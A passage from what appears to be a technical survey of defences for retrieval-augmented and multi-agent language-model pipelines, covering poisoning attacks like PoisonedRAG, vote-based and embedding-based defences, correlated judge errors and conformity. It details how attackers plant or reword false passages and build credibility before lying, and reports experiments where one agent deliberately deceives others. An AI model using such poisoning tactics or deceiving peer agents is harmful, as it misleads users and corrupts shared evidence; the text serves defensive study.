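The method detected followers that copied everything, however many there were. But four falsifiers that answered most other questions accurately could overturn one true answer. Overturning five took far more falsifiers, because each extra lie added another shared error. The method therefore protects much better against a source that lies regularly than against one that stays credible in order to lie about a single important claim.

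None of the other systems has a proven defence against this. Hwang and colleagues warn that a hacked account could suddenly start spreading falsehoods while it still has a good rating, because RA-RAG updates its estimates only periodically. Updating after every query would shorten the delay, but the first lie would still be weighted by the account's old record. Jiang and colleagues analyse one question at a time and leave for future work reputations that build up over many questions.

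A pipeline's builder can limit how much weight a source gains from its track record. In log-odds, a report from a source with an estimated reliability of 0.98 has a weight of 3.89, so it takes five denials from independent sources with a reliability of 0.7 to outweigh it. If the pipeline caps every estimate at 0.9, three denials are enough. The cap also reduces the weight of sources that really are more reliable than 0.9, so it makes most sense where anyone can easily build a good record, for example by reprinting accurate agency stories for a year.

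## Limiting the effect of a few planted passages

An attacker can also do this without first building a good record. If a pipeline searches a collection that outsiders can add to, such as the web or a shared wiki, an attacker can plant passages that all give the same false answer to one question. The search returns them whenever someone asks that question. Researchers call this poisoning. The attacker needs no access to the model or its prompt.

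PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues described in 2024, is a common test for later defences and needs very few planted passages. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) planted one PoisonedRAG passage among ten search results. Mistral-7B, a small open model, then gave the attacker's answer to 80% of questions about recent news and 37% of Google queries. In *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted five passages per question in a pipeline that read five at a time, and GPT-3.5 answered no question correctly in any of three sets of 100.

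Planting more passages helps the attacker, though one is often enough. In the tests in *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), the attack succeeded on 42 of 100 Google queries with one planted passage and 59 with five. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one document, the count rose from 35 to 77. Merging copies into one would therefore not be enough to protect a model that reads all its passages in one prompt.

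### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, the defence that Xiang and colleagues propose, keeps the passages apart so that a planted one cannot affect how the model reads the others. It works as follows:

1. The search returns ten passages.
2. The model answers the question ten times, seeing one passage each time. It replies "I don't know" if the passage has nothing relevant.
3. The software drops the "I don't know" replies.
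4. It combines the remaining answers by a rule that limits how much any one of them can count.

For multiple-choice questions, the rule is a majority vote. Each planted passage takes one of the ten places, pushes out the lowest-ranked honest passage and adds at most one vote to a false answer. The correct answer therefore wins if its lead among the remaining honest passages is greater than the number of planted passages.

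The table shows this calculation for three questions. For the first, all ten honest passages support the correct answer. For the second, the top-ranked passage is honestly mistaken, the next six are correct, and the last three are irrelevant. The third is a data void, where only the top passage addresses the question. Each cell lists the votes for the correct answer, then the most votes a false answer could get.

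| Planted passages | All ten correct | Six correct, one mistaken | One correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 6 to 2 | 1 to 1 |
| 2 | 8 to 2 | 6 to 3 | 1 to 2 |
| 3 | 7 to 3 | 6 to 4 | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | 6 to 4 | 5 to 5 | 1 to 4 |
| 5 | 5 to 5 | 4 to 6 | 1 to 5 |

The guarantee fails with five planted passages in the best case, four on the second question, and one on the third, which is the data void. No other way of counting votes would help on the third question, because counting can't distinguish one honest passage from one planted passage.

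Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Lima" and "He was born in Lima" are different strings. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps those that appear in enough answers. The model then writes the final answer from these keywords without seeing any passage. At the default setting, when all ten passages yield an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two answers, so one planted passage cannot add a new keyword, but two can. A higher threshold stops more planted passages but also discards correct keywords that appear in only a few answers.

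Another version, better suited to long answers, combines the model's predictions one word at a time. For each possible next word, it adds up the probabilities the model gives when reading each passage separately. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a planted passage can add at most 1 to any word's total.

### What the certificate promises

A certificate is a proof that the answer to a particular question will be correct no matter what an attacker writes in up to a stated number of passages. For the keyword method, the software sorts the keywords from the genuine passages by frequency. The filter will always keep the common keywords and drop the rare ones, but the attacker can affect whether it keeps those in between. The software therefore generates a final answer for every combination of these in-between keywords, and certifies the question only if all the answers are correct. If there are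 more than 15 such keywords, it counts the question as uncertified without running this check.

Certified accuracy is the share of test questions that pass. The table gives results for the keyword method on 100 questions per set, with one planted passage among ten.

| Model and questions | Accuracy, no attack | Certified accuracy | PoisonedRAG, no defence: accuracy / attack success | PoisonedRAG, RobustRAG: accuracy / attack success |
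|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, recent news | 71% | 38% | 16% / 80% | 72% / 15% |
| Mistral-7B, Google queries | 61% | 26% | 41% / 37% | 64% / 12% |
| Llama-2-7B, recent news | 64% | 34% | 9% / 76% | 64% / 11% |
| Llama-2-7B, Google queries | 56% | 31% | 33% / 38% | 55% / 9% |

Mistral-7B answered 72% of questions about recent news correctly under this attack, but the certificate guarantees only 38%. Its accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between the two. A stronger attack could lower the 72%, but the guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the method, the model and the question. Certified accuracy was much higher with majority voting on multiple-choice questions, at 71% for Mistral-7B and 69% for Llama-2-7B.

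Nobody can compute this certificate for a live question, because doing so requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be honest. The certificate instead describes a pipeline's performance on a test set. It also assumes a limit on the number of planted passages. Xiang and colleagues argue that this number will be small in web search because an attacker is unlikely to capture most of the top results. Their argument is reasonable for popular questions but much weaker for the obscure ones on which chatbots cited Pravda sites.

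Keeping passages apart makes it harder to answer a question that needs facts from two of them. Putting several passages in each prompt helps, but leaves fewer votes. With three per prompt, the word-by-word version regained the seven percentage points of accuracy it had lost on recent news. But ten passages then make only four groups, so two planted passages in different groups can tie a vote.

### Comparing passages by meaning

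Later methods use fewer model calls by trying to find the honest majority before the model answers. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It computes an embedding for each group and looks for the group at the centre of the tightest cluster containing more than half of the groups. It then averages the embeddings of that group's three passages, giving more weight to those closest to the question, and passes the average to the model.

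The method needs more than half of the groups to be free of planted passages. One planted passage appears in 21 of the 56 groups, so 35 are clean, which is enough. With two planted passages, only 20 groups are clean, so the guarantee no longer holds. A plain vote over eight passages would tolerate three planted ones if all eight would otherwise agree. In the main tests, 20% of the eight passages were planted, which must mean one or two, so some of the tests may fall outside the proof.

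The proof gives an upper limit on the angle by which planted passages can move the central embedding. If a ball of radius *R* around the original centre still covers most of the groups after the attack, the centre can move by at most 2*R*, or 3*R* with the faster approximate search that the software uses. For Mistral-7B on Google queries, the limit averaged 1.23 radians (about 70 degrees) under PoisonedRAG. This limit is loose, since embeddings 90 degrees apart have a similarity of zero.

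The limit also applies to the meaning of the model's input and does not guarantee anything about the answer. A report and its denial can have very similar embeddings, so a small shift could reverse a verdict. The limit does not reliably rank models by robustness, although Tan and colleagues propose it as a robustness measure. On the same queries and attack, Vicuna-7B had a looser limit than Qwen3-8B (1.74 against 1.01), but attacks on it succeeded less often (1% against 6%).

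*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each passage changes the internal state of a second language model, which the attacker is assumed not to have access to. The software records this state when the model reads the question alone, and again when it reads the question with one passage. The difference is a vector, a list of numbers giving the direction and size of the change. Part of this change is common to all the passages because they concern the same topic. The software limits very large changes and then subtracts the average, leaving what is particular to each passage.

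The method estimates the direction most passages share by taking the geometric median of their vectors, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. On a line, this is the ordinary median. Each vector pulls the point towards itself with the same strength regardless of distance, so a planted passage gains no extra influence by being extreme. If more than half of the vectors lie close together, their combined pull keeps the point near them.

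RAGSentinel scores each passage by its distance from this point and from its nearest neighbours. It discards those beyond a cutoff and gives the model at most five of the original ten. Quan and colleagues prove that the remaining passages will all be honest if planted passages make up less than half of the ten, the honest ones lie close together, and every planted one lies far enough from every honest one. They acknowledge that some false passages may not meet the last condition. A builder cannot check that condition on a live question without knowing which passages are false.

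The next table shows both methods under PoisonedRAG with Mistral-7B. MS-MARCO is a set of search-engine questions. Each cell gives accuracy, then attack success rate.

| Planted passages | Defence | Google queries | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of eight | None | 0.26 / 0.46 | 0.17 / 0.48 | 0.33 / 0.18 |
| 20% of eight | RobustRAG | 0.66 / 0.09 | 0.56 / 0.24 | 0.66 / 0.12 |
| 20% of eight | PRA-RAG | 0.62 / 0.01 | 0.37 / 0.03 | 0.63 / 0.01 |
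| One of ten | None | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.38 / 0.60 | 0.59 / 0.34 |
| One of ten | RobustRAG | 0.69 / 0.11 | 0.57 / 0.30 | 0.87 / 0.03 |
| One of ten | RAGSentinel | 0.63 / 0.04 | 0.63 / 0.09 | 0.77 / 0.05 |

The newer methods usually let through fewer of the attacker's answers, but RobustRAG gave more correct answers in five of the six comparisons. On HotpotQA, PRA-RAG let 3% of attacks succeed but answered only 37% of questions correctly, so on the other 60% the model gave neither the attacker's answer nor the correct one. That result may be preferable if the pipeline can answer "unsure", but accuracy matters more if it always has to give an answer.

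PRA-RAG's figures also depend on passing the averaged embedding to the model. When Tan and colleagues passed the three chosen passages as text instead, attack success on Google queries rose from 1% to 9% and accuracy fell from 62% to 47%. Results for a model that accepts only text would probably be closer to 9% and 47%.

When there was no attack, RAGSentinel reduced accuracy by about six percentage points, averaged over three models and three sets of questions. The largest drops were for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.76 to 0.61 on HotpotQA and from 0.86 to 0.72 on MS-MARCO. RAGSentinel's protection also weakened before half the passages were planted. With two planted passages out of ten, attack success stayed below 14%, but from about four, the attacker's answer became more common than the correct one. Four out of ten still satisfies the proof's majority condition, so other conditions of the proof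 must have failed.

### Filtering suspicious passages

Cheng and colleagues' RAGuard instead filters passages by their language and their similarity to the question. (The system in *RAGuard* (2026) shares the name but is unrelated.) It retrieves 15 passages when the model needs five, so that planted ones make up a smaller share, and splits each passage in two. A small language model, GPT-2, is used to measure each half's perplexity, which is higher when the wording is harder to predict. RAGuard rejects a passage if either half has unusually high perplexity, if the two halves' perplexities differ by an unusual amount, or if the passage is unusually similar to the question. The cutoffs come from 1,000 texts drawn at random from the collection.

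With five planted passages per question, it gave these results:

| Share of questions answered correctly | Google queries | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Removal of exact duplicates | 0.132 | 0.206 | 0.167 |
| RobustRAG | 0.632 | 0.574 | 0.530 |
| RAGuard | 0.999 | 0.973 | 0.988 |

The study reports no attack success rates. RAGuard missed 4% to 8% of planted passages and wrongly rejected 3% to 10% of honest ones. Without an attack, the pipeline answered nearly every question correctly, so its questions were much easier for it than the other studies' questions were for their pipelines.

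As described, the similarity test would reject almost every relevant passage, honest or planted, which is hard to reconcile with these results. The cutoff is being closer to the question than 97.5% of a random sample, and the 15 closest passages out of more than two million should nearly all exceed it. The software presumably sets the cutoff differently, and anyone who reimplements the method should check this step first. The accompanying proof adds little assurance because, for 500 planted texts in a collection of 2.7 million, it guarantees correct answers to less than 0.01% of questions.

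RAGuard tests each passage separately, so it can work even when most passages are planted. But it only catches planted passages that read oddly or match the question too closely, and a fluent false article doesn't have to do either. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) adds that the passages released with PoisonedRAG share a feature that filters can exploit, which makes some published results look better than they should.

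### Scores from a panel of judges

The geometric median can also combine numerical scores from a panel of models, such as ratings of an answer's accuracy and helpfulness. Panels usually report the average. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) replaces the average with the geometric median and leaves the rest of the panel unchanged.

A single faulty judge can move an average by any amount. Suppose nine judges give a score of 4 and the tenth gives *x*. The average is (36 + *x*)/10, so a score of 1,004 moves it to 104. A larger panel reduces the effect of any given score, but a more extreme score can make up the difference. The geometric median of these ten scores stays at 4 whatever *x* is.

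In practice, rejecting any score outside a scale from 0 to 5 removes most of this danger, because the tenth judge can then lower the average only to 3.6. The error in the proof is unlimited only if the pipeline accepts impossible scores. Real judges do fail in less extreme ways. For example, the software sometimes cannot read a reply and records zeros. This happened in 0.6% of replies on one dataset and 3.4% on another, and in 33% of replies from the smallest model.

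The breakdown point of a method is the smallest share of bad inputs that can push its result arbitrarily far. A single bad input can do this to an average, while the geometric median has a breakdown point of one half, the highest that any method of this kind can achieve. With three judges, the geometric median withstands one bad score but not two.

Two judges can fail on the same question even when each has a low failure rate. If each of three judges fails independently 30% of the time, at least two fail on 22% of questions. At a 40% failure rate, that rises to 35%. In one test at 40%, with extremely wrong scores inserted, the typical error was about 4,951 for the average and 9.2 for the geometric median. Even the geometric median's estimate was useless, because its error was more than twice the width of the 0-to-4 scale.

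When the researchers instead set 30% of the scores to random combinations of the lowest and highest values, the typical error of one three-judge panel fell from about 1.45 to 1.18. Because these scores stay within the scale, this test better shows what the method adds to a pipeline that already checks for impossible values. With no inserted errors, the method was at most 6.4% less accurate than averaging, and averaging did slightly better when errors were small and scattered evenly around the truth. All the inserted errors were synthetic.

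Adding judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. Acharya and colleagues derive a formula for the effective number of judges that is the same as the one for reports that share an origin. They measured correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 between judges in whether their scores were close to the true score, so three judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.45, a panel of any size would be equivalent to no more than 2.2 independent judges.

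They also prove that correlation leaves the limit on the geometric median's error unchanged and only lowers the probability that the limit holds. That probability is at least 1 − 1/(β²*N*_eff), where *N*_eff is the effective number of judges and β is a safety margin that must be below one half. Because β² is less than 0.25, the formula gives a probability above zero only when the effective number exceeds 4, which these judges could never reach, although the researchers describe the guarantee as meaningful for their panels. The support for using the method on a small panel of similar models therefore comes from the experiments.

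### When copies fill the retrieved set

Voting, PRA-RAG, RAGSentinel and RoPoLL all assume that honest reports outnumber false ones among the items they combine. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) states the same assumption for its own filter, which removes passages that receive an unusually large share of the model's attention. An attacker can violate this assumption by rewriting one lie six times, without fooling the model, because the methods count passages without checking their sources.

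Removing copies before a vote can restore the honest majority. Suppose a pipeline retrieves ten passages, of which four are independent reports that no ban took place and six are copies of one false story. The false story wins the vote six to four, but loses four to one if the pipeline merges the copies. The pipeline can then fill the five free places with further search results, although this helps only if more honest passages exist. In the collections that Cheng and colleagues examined, most questions had no more than five relevant passages.

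The step can also make matters worse when the detector catches legitimate copies more easily than planted ones. Newspapers reprint agency stories nearly word for word, while an attacker can have a model reword each passage.

| Passages retrieved | Vote before merging, true to false | Vote after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent true reports, six copies of a lie | 4 to 6 | 4 to 1 |
| Six reprints of a true agency story, four rewrites of a lie, only the reprints detected | 6 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
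| The same ten passages, reprints and rewrites both detected | 6 to 4 | 1 to 1 |

In the second row, removing copies makes the attacker's answer win a vote that the true answer would otherwise have won. A detector that compares only wording, like the one in the news experiments, would produce this result. A pipeline that votes after merging therefore also needs to detect rewrites. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, removing exact duplicates raised accuracy only to between 13% and 21%, presumably because few of the planted passages were identical.

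The tie in the third row is the correct result when the pipeline has no other information about the two origins. The pipeline could break the tie using estimates of source reliability, or it could answer "unsure" and search for a third origin.

### Discarding a correct minority report

Any method that favors the majority will sometimes discard the only correct report, because it cannot distinguish that report from a planted one. Suppose a country changed its leader this morning, and nine of the ten retrieved passages name the old leader while one names the new one. A vote returns the old name, and a method that removes outliers may delete the new report before it reaches the model.

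Filters remove some passages even from clean search results. When nothing was planted, the attention filter in *Through the Stealth Lens* had an average false-positive rate of 0.24, counting any removal as an error, and accuracy fell by 4 to 6%. The paper calls this acceptable because losing a few passages from a mostly honest set seldom changes the answer. That reasoning fails when the filter removes the only passage with the current fact.

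Some filters try to protect honest passages that are outnumbered by looking for groups of suspiciously similar passages. *GuardRAG* (2026) describes one case where this worked and one where it failed. In the first, five planted passages named the wrong award for a footballer and one honest passage named the right one. The system removed the planted group and kept the honest passage, which would have lost a vote five to one. In the second, five planted passages named the wrong county and four honest ones named the right county. Because the two sets were so similar in meaning, the system grouped them together and deleted all nine, leaving a single irrelevant passage.

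A pipeline can limit this damage by recording the passages it discards. If those passages agree on a different answer, or if nothing relevant remains, it can report the conflict and include both sets of passages. For facts that change, such as who holds an office, it can also compare dates before voting. Older reports that were correct when published are poor evidence against a newer one, so they should not each count as a vote against it. But an attacker can put today's date on a false story, so the pipeline should look for confirmation from a second origin before accepting a recent change.

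## When the reports come from other models

Many pipelines use models as sources. Suppose three chatbots all give the answer that Zelensky banned Truth Social. They may have retrieved the same Pravda article or learned the same error in training, or two of them may have had the third's answer in their input and repeated it.

| Cause of agreement | How to detect it | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
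| Shared evidence | Compare the documents each model read | Documents with a separate origin |
| Shared training | Give the models claims of known truth, without documents, and see whether they miss the same ones | Checks against sources |
| Conformity | Compare each model's answer before and after it sees the others | Answers recorded before the models exchange them |

These causes often combine. When one model reads a document several times, as in Bara's revenue experiment, the readings share both the document's errors and the model's own.

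### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard's questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

That percentage covers only the questions both models answered wrongly. Suppose two models each miss 20 of 100 questions, and 10 of those are the same questions. A rate of 60% means they give the same wrong answer to 6 of those 10. If each question had three equally tempting wrong answers, chance would produce about 3 matches. Shared training may not explain all of the excess, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others. The percentage also doesn't measure how often both models fail on the same question. For true-or-false claims, only that frequency matters, because two wrong verdicts always match.

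*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) proposes a measure for true-or-false claims called false-consensus lift. It is the share of false claims that every judge accepts, divided by the share expected if the judges made their errors independently. The expected share is the product of the rates at which the individual judges accept false claims. If three judges each accept 20% of false claims, all three would be expected to accept 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of them. If all three actually accept 8%, the lift is 10.

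Their main panel consisted of small models from three companies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The researchers took true claims from FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, and changed a number, a named entity or an attribute in each. The judges received only the claim, without documents or one another's verdicts, so neither shared evidence nor conformity can explain the results. The table covers the altered claims that a stronger model, GPT-4o, correctly rejected. Its expected rates are calculated from the observed rates and the lifts.

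| Altered detail | False claims | All three judges accepted | Expected if independent | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 214 | 15.9% | 5.1% | 3.13 |
| Entity | 286 | 3.1% | 0.17% | 18.13 |
| Attribute | 296 | 0.3% | 0.006% | 54.55 |

The highest lift comes from the panel's safest category, and it is based on a single claim out of 296. Lift can rise as judges get better. Three judges that all miss the same 20% of false claims have a lift of 25, while three that all miss the same 5% have a lift of 400. An auditor should therefore report the observed rate next to the lift.

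A lift above 1 also doesn't prove that training caused the shared errors. Suppose half the false claims are easy and no judge misses them, while each judge independently misses 40% of the hard half. Each judge then misses 20% overall, but all three miss 3.2%, a lift of 4. Zhou and Lin left out the claims that GPT-4o missed to reduce this effect, but acknowledge that some of it remains. Whether the shared errors come from training or from the difficulty of the claims, a unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than one would expect from the judges' individual accuracy.

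### Sending a risky panel's claims for checking

JuryProbe uses the lift to decide when a panel needs sources. The builder first tests the panel on claims already known to be true or false. The panel counts as high-risk if the lift exceeds 1.5, the average correlation between the judges' misses exceeds 0.15, and randomly shuffling each judge's misses rarely produces as many unanimous errors (*p* < 0.05). From then on, the judges on a high-risk panel recheck every claim the panel accepts by majority, this time with a trusted source in the prompt. Claims the panel rejects stay rejected.

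The next table compares this policy with three others on 150 true and 150 false claims, with results averaged over ten random splits. Each cell gives the result for altered numbers, then for altered entities.

| Policy | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Judge calls with a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote without sources | 42.7% / 11.9% | 58.1% / 63.9% | 0 / 0 |
| Check only when judges disagree | 20.1% / 3.5% | 76.2% / 84.1% | 420 / 306 |
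| JuryProbe | 0% / 0% | 58.1% / 63.9% | 454 / 341 |
| Check every claim | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 900 / 900 |

Checking only the disputed claims is a common way to save money, but it misses every false claim that the judges accept unanimously. JuryProbe catches those, but it loses about 40% of the true claims because it never revisits a rejection. If sources are cheap to obtain, checking every claim is better here.

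For a high-risk panel, the policy is the same as checking every claim the panel accepts, so the lift only helps decide whether checking is worthwhile. On claims that contradicted themselves, which the judges rarely accepted, the rule rated the panel low-risk in all ten splits. Skipping the checks saved about 85 source lookups per 300 claims and raised the share of false claims accepted from 0.9% to 1.3%. That low-risk rating applies only to the kind of claim tested. When the researchers replaced the self-contradictory claims with ones containing altered numbers, the unchecked panel accepted 42.9% of the false ones.

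The zeros in the table come from favourable conditions, since each altered claim differed by one detail from a source that directly contradicted it. When a simple keyword search supplied the sources for scientific claims, checking lowered the acceptance of false claims from 21.1% to 2.1%, but also lowered the acceptance of true claims from 59.5% to 32.6%. The policy also assumes that nobody has planted false passages among the sources.

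### What agreement cannot show

JuryProbe needs claims already known to be true or false because agreement alone doesn't show whether the models are right. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) proves this for agents that all rely on the same representation of the items, meaning the features they can detect. If the agents' outputs depend on the truth only through those features, no statistic of the outputs can distinguish a right consensus from a wrong one.

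Suppose a group of models can detect only whether a claim sounds plausible. Of 1,000 claims, every model accepts the 600 that sound plausible and rejects the other 400. If 80% of the plausible claims and 30% of the others are true, the group accepts 120 false claims and rejects 120 true ones, for an error rate of 24%. Adding more models of the same kind cannot reduce that rate.

Now suppose that 20% of the plausible claims and 70% of the others are true. Every model gives the same outputs as before, but the group is wrong 76% of the time. Counting votes, comparing models or measuring their consistency gives identical results in the two cases.

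Giving some agents a source that the others lack can lower the error, but showing that it has requires known answers or a further assumption. The methods for estimating trust from agreement rely on such assumptions. Chang and Zhang make this point about Dawid–Skene, a classic method for estimating each rater's error rate without known answers. It can recover how often agents depart from a hidden pattern they share, but the agents' outputs cannot show that the pattern is the truth.

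Random checks solve the problem if they include rejected items, because rechecking only accepted claims finds false acceptances but not true claims that were rejected. In Chang and Zhang's example, three AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 papers to human experts, who accept 120. If the experts also read 192 of the other 800, chosen at random, they can estimate the number of acceptable papers the reviewers missed, with a margin of error of 50 papers at 95% confidence. Adding more AI reviewers does not increase the required sample size.

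Records of who nominated each paper give a rougher estimate without extra reading. Of the acceptable papers that the third reviewer did not nominate, the first reviewer alone nominated 30, the second alone nominated 30, and both nominated 6. If being nominated by one of these two reviewers doesn't make a paper less likely to be nominated by the other, the group missed at least 30 × 30/6 = 150 acceptable papers. Low overlap can therefore reveal that agents are missing a lot, but agents that overlap heavily may still be wrong.

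### Several analysts and one misleading feed

Agents can also independently judge the same misleading evidence. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) selected and ordered truthful social media posts so that readers would infer a rumour the posts did not establish. In one feed, posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet near the start of the Charlie Hebdo attack and later reported his death. A model concluded that he was the first victim, though no post gave the order of deaths.

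The study covered 1,090 rumours from six events. Five runs of a model read each feed without seeing one another's answers. Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. A majority vote of the five runs left acceptance between 59.6% and 75.0%, depending on the group of models. A judge that read the feed and all five reports accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%.

A vote was unlikely to help. If each run accepts a rumour with probability 0.7, a majority of five accepts it with probability 0.84, even when the runs err independently. The judge received the same posts and five explanations of why they supported the rumour.

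This experiment is relevant because five analysts with one feed have one body of evidence. However, it did not repeat a false statement, and an unsupported claim is not necessarily false. Hu and colleagues also tried a monitor that checks whether any single post, if accurate, would establish the claim. Giving the models the monitor's assessment improved their decisions to accept or reject claims by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. But the monitor also found no such post in 61% of comparison feeds, which promoted claims that were not rumours, so a strict version of this check would reject many sound claims.

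### Switching to the group's answer

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested conformity with 400 multiple-choice questions. They chose questions that their main model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered correctly with a probability above 0.8. They then showed it arguments that three other models had already written for one wrong answer, and counted how often it switched.

| What the model saw | Switched to a wrong answer |
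|---|---|
| A user insisting on the wrong answer | 44.0% |
| Three unnamed arguments | 35.8% |
| Three unnamed arguments and a sentence stating that all three agree | 81.0% |
| Three arguments from named models, with the same kind of sentence | 75.8% |
| The named arguments, presented as the model's own earlier messages | 97.8% |
| The named arguments, presented as the output of a tool | 98.0% |

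A model can be right to change its answer after hearing from three peers. On a yes-or-no question, three independent peers who disagree, each with a reliability of 0.7, should lower its confidence from 0.8 to 0.24. The model's error was to respond to the sentence announcing that the peers agreed. That sentence more than doubled the rate of switching, but it added no information because the three arguments already in the prompt all supported the same answer. Builders should leave such sentences out of prompts.

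The effect of presentation is also a concern for pipelines, which often pass search results and other agents' replies to a model as tool output. When the arguments of four peers arrived in a user's message, the model mostly kept its answer unless all four opposed it. When the arguments appeared as the model's own earlier messages, opposition from three of the four was enough to change its answer, and the rate of switching was 47.5 percentage points higher.

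One peer arguing for the correct answer cut switching by 54 to 73 percentage points. The best warning in the system prompt cut it by 65 points for the kind of pressure it was written for, but by only 14 to 28 for other kinds. The peer helped because it was right, and the operators of a live pipeline cannot know in advance which agent will be right. They can at least have the pipeline include minority answers and their arguments when it passes results on.

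Kumarappan and Mujoo compared four families of models before and after the training that teaches chatbots to please users, which people often blame for such switching. The models switched at least as often before that training in 10 of 12 comparisons, so choosing a less agreeable chatbot may not be enough.

### A falsehood that outlasts its source

In many agent systems, each member holds only part of the evidence and must rely on the others' reports. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested such groups with 120 stories about an object that moves from place to place. Each of five agents sees some of the moves, and together they have enough information to work out where the object ends up.

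In one story, a turnip goes from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle, and finally back to the pantry. Two agents, Hannah and Lucas, see the last move. Both report it in the honest version, but in the deceptive version Hannah invents a further move back to the green bottle. The agents exchange testimony, discuss it in three rounds and vote after each round.

The researchers ran both versions of every story with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, using five copies of one model at a time. They excluded the vote of the agent that lies in the deceptive version, and a majority of the remaining agents found the right place in 72.50% of honest runs and 14.17% of deceptive ones. In about half of the failed deceptive runs, a majority chose the false location, and in the rest the agents did not agree on a location.

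About 85% of the gap appeared after the agents read the testimony but before they discussed it. Discussion widened the gap by nine points. The other agents endorsed the deceiver's account in about 71% of their statements, compared with 25% for the honest witness's account.

To find out whether the deceiver had to stay, the researchers ran a version with GPT-5.5 in which the deceiver testified and then left. The remaining agents reached a correct majority in 37 of 120 stories, compared with 93 when the same agent left without testifying. In the last round after the deceiver had testified and left, 273 of the honest agents' statements still cited the false account, and 197 endorsed it. Once a bad source's claims have entered other agents' reports, the builder of a pipeline therefore has to remove the source and also find and withdraw what those agents derived from it.

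It was sometimes reasonable to believe the deceiver. An invented later move can be consistent with everything the honest agents saw, and this kind of lie did the most damage. The experiment therefore measures both how much a group depends on a key witness and how readily it amplifies a falsehood. The amplification is still visible in the chains of reports. By the last round, agents that had only the false account were on average 2.66 steps from the original testimony, compared with 1.33 for agents that had only the true one.

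### Repeated evidence in agent memory

An agent with a long-term memory can create false corroboration on its own. It retrieves an old note, uses it in an answer, and stores a summary of that answer as a new note. In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) use "Memory Echo" to mean the extra exposure an old claim gains this way without new evidence. The claim may have been right when the agent first stored it and become wrong later, such as a recommendation of whole milk for a user who now needs oat milk.

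The researchers ran 190 questions through four memory systems, each with three histories. In one history, the agent stored an old answer once. In another, it also retrieved the answer six times. In the third, it wrote a new note after each of the six retrievals. Every memory then received the same verified correction.

To measure the effect, they calculated echo density, the share of the retrieved list that descends from the old answer. An entry at rank *r* has a weight of 1/log₂(*r* + 1), which is multiplied by the entry's similarity to the old answer if the entry descends from that answer. Suppose a search returns five entries, and those at ranks 1, 2 and 4 are exact repeats of the old answer. The repeats have weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.43, and all five weights add up to 2.95, so the density is 0.70. If unrelated entries replace the repeats at ranks 2 and 4, the density drops to 0.34.

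The density of the old answer rose sharply in all four systems when the agent wrote new notes, but barely changed when the agent retrieved the answer without writing. The density then stayed high through 30 further searches with no further writing. A correction therefore has to compete with every note derived from the claim it replaces.

The proposed remedy records each note's parent, groups all descendants of one source into a family, and admits only one note per family to the prompt. That note could still be outdated, so the remedy then drops any note that a verified correction has superseded. Finally, it checks the draft answer against the remaining authoritative evidence. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 92.0% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78.2% to 91.6% with Kimi K2.6. The corrections came from the benchmark's own answers, so the gain would probably be smaller in a pipeline that cannot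 verify its corrections.

When several agents share a memory, notes under different authors' names may come from the same source. *Beyond Memory Majority* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Correlation-Aware Memory Arbitration (CAMA). A neural network assigns each retrieved note to one or more evidence slots, each representing a separate underlying source. Recorded links between notes influence the assignment but do not fully determine it, because whether notes are redundant depends on the question. For example, two notes from one annual report may be redundant for a question about revenue alone but complementary for a question about both revenue and staff numbers.

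A slot's presence is the strongest assignment of any note to it, so extra notes from the same source add nothing. CAMA then calculates an effective number of sources:

*N*_eff = (Σ *pⱼ*^α)^(1/(1 − α))

Here *pⱼ* is slot *j*'s share of the total presence, and α sets how much the larger shares count. If five notes draw on the same web page and a sixth has its own source, both slots have a presence of 1 and a share of 0.5, so the effective number is 2. CAMA averages the notes' support within each slot, so a five-to-one vote becomes one-to-one before CAMA adjusts for reliability.

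If the effective number is too low or the answer too uncertain, CAMA searches again with different wording or follows a note back to its parent, which can reveal that two apparently separate notes came from one report. Lin and colleagues report that the system outperformed existing methods on several benchmarks. Without recorded links, the network has to infer independence from the notes alone, and Bara's proof shows that identical reports with different histories are then impossible to tell apart. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends storing each memory's source, period of validity and known conflicts with its text.

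### Comparing remedies for groups of agents

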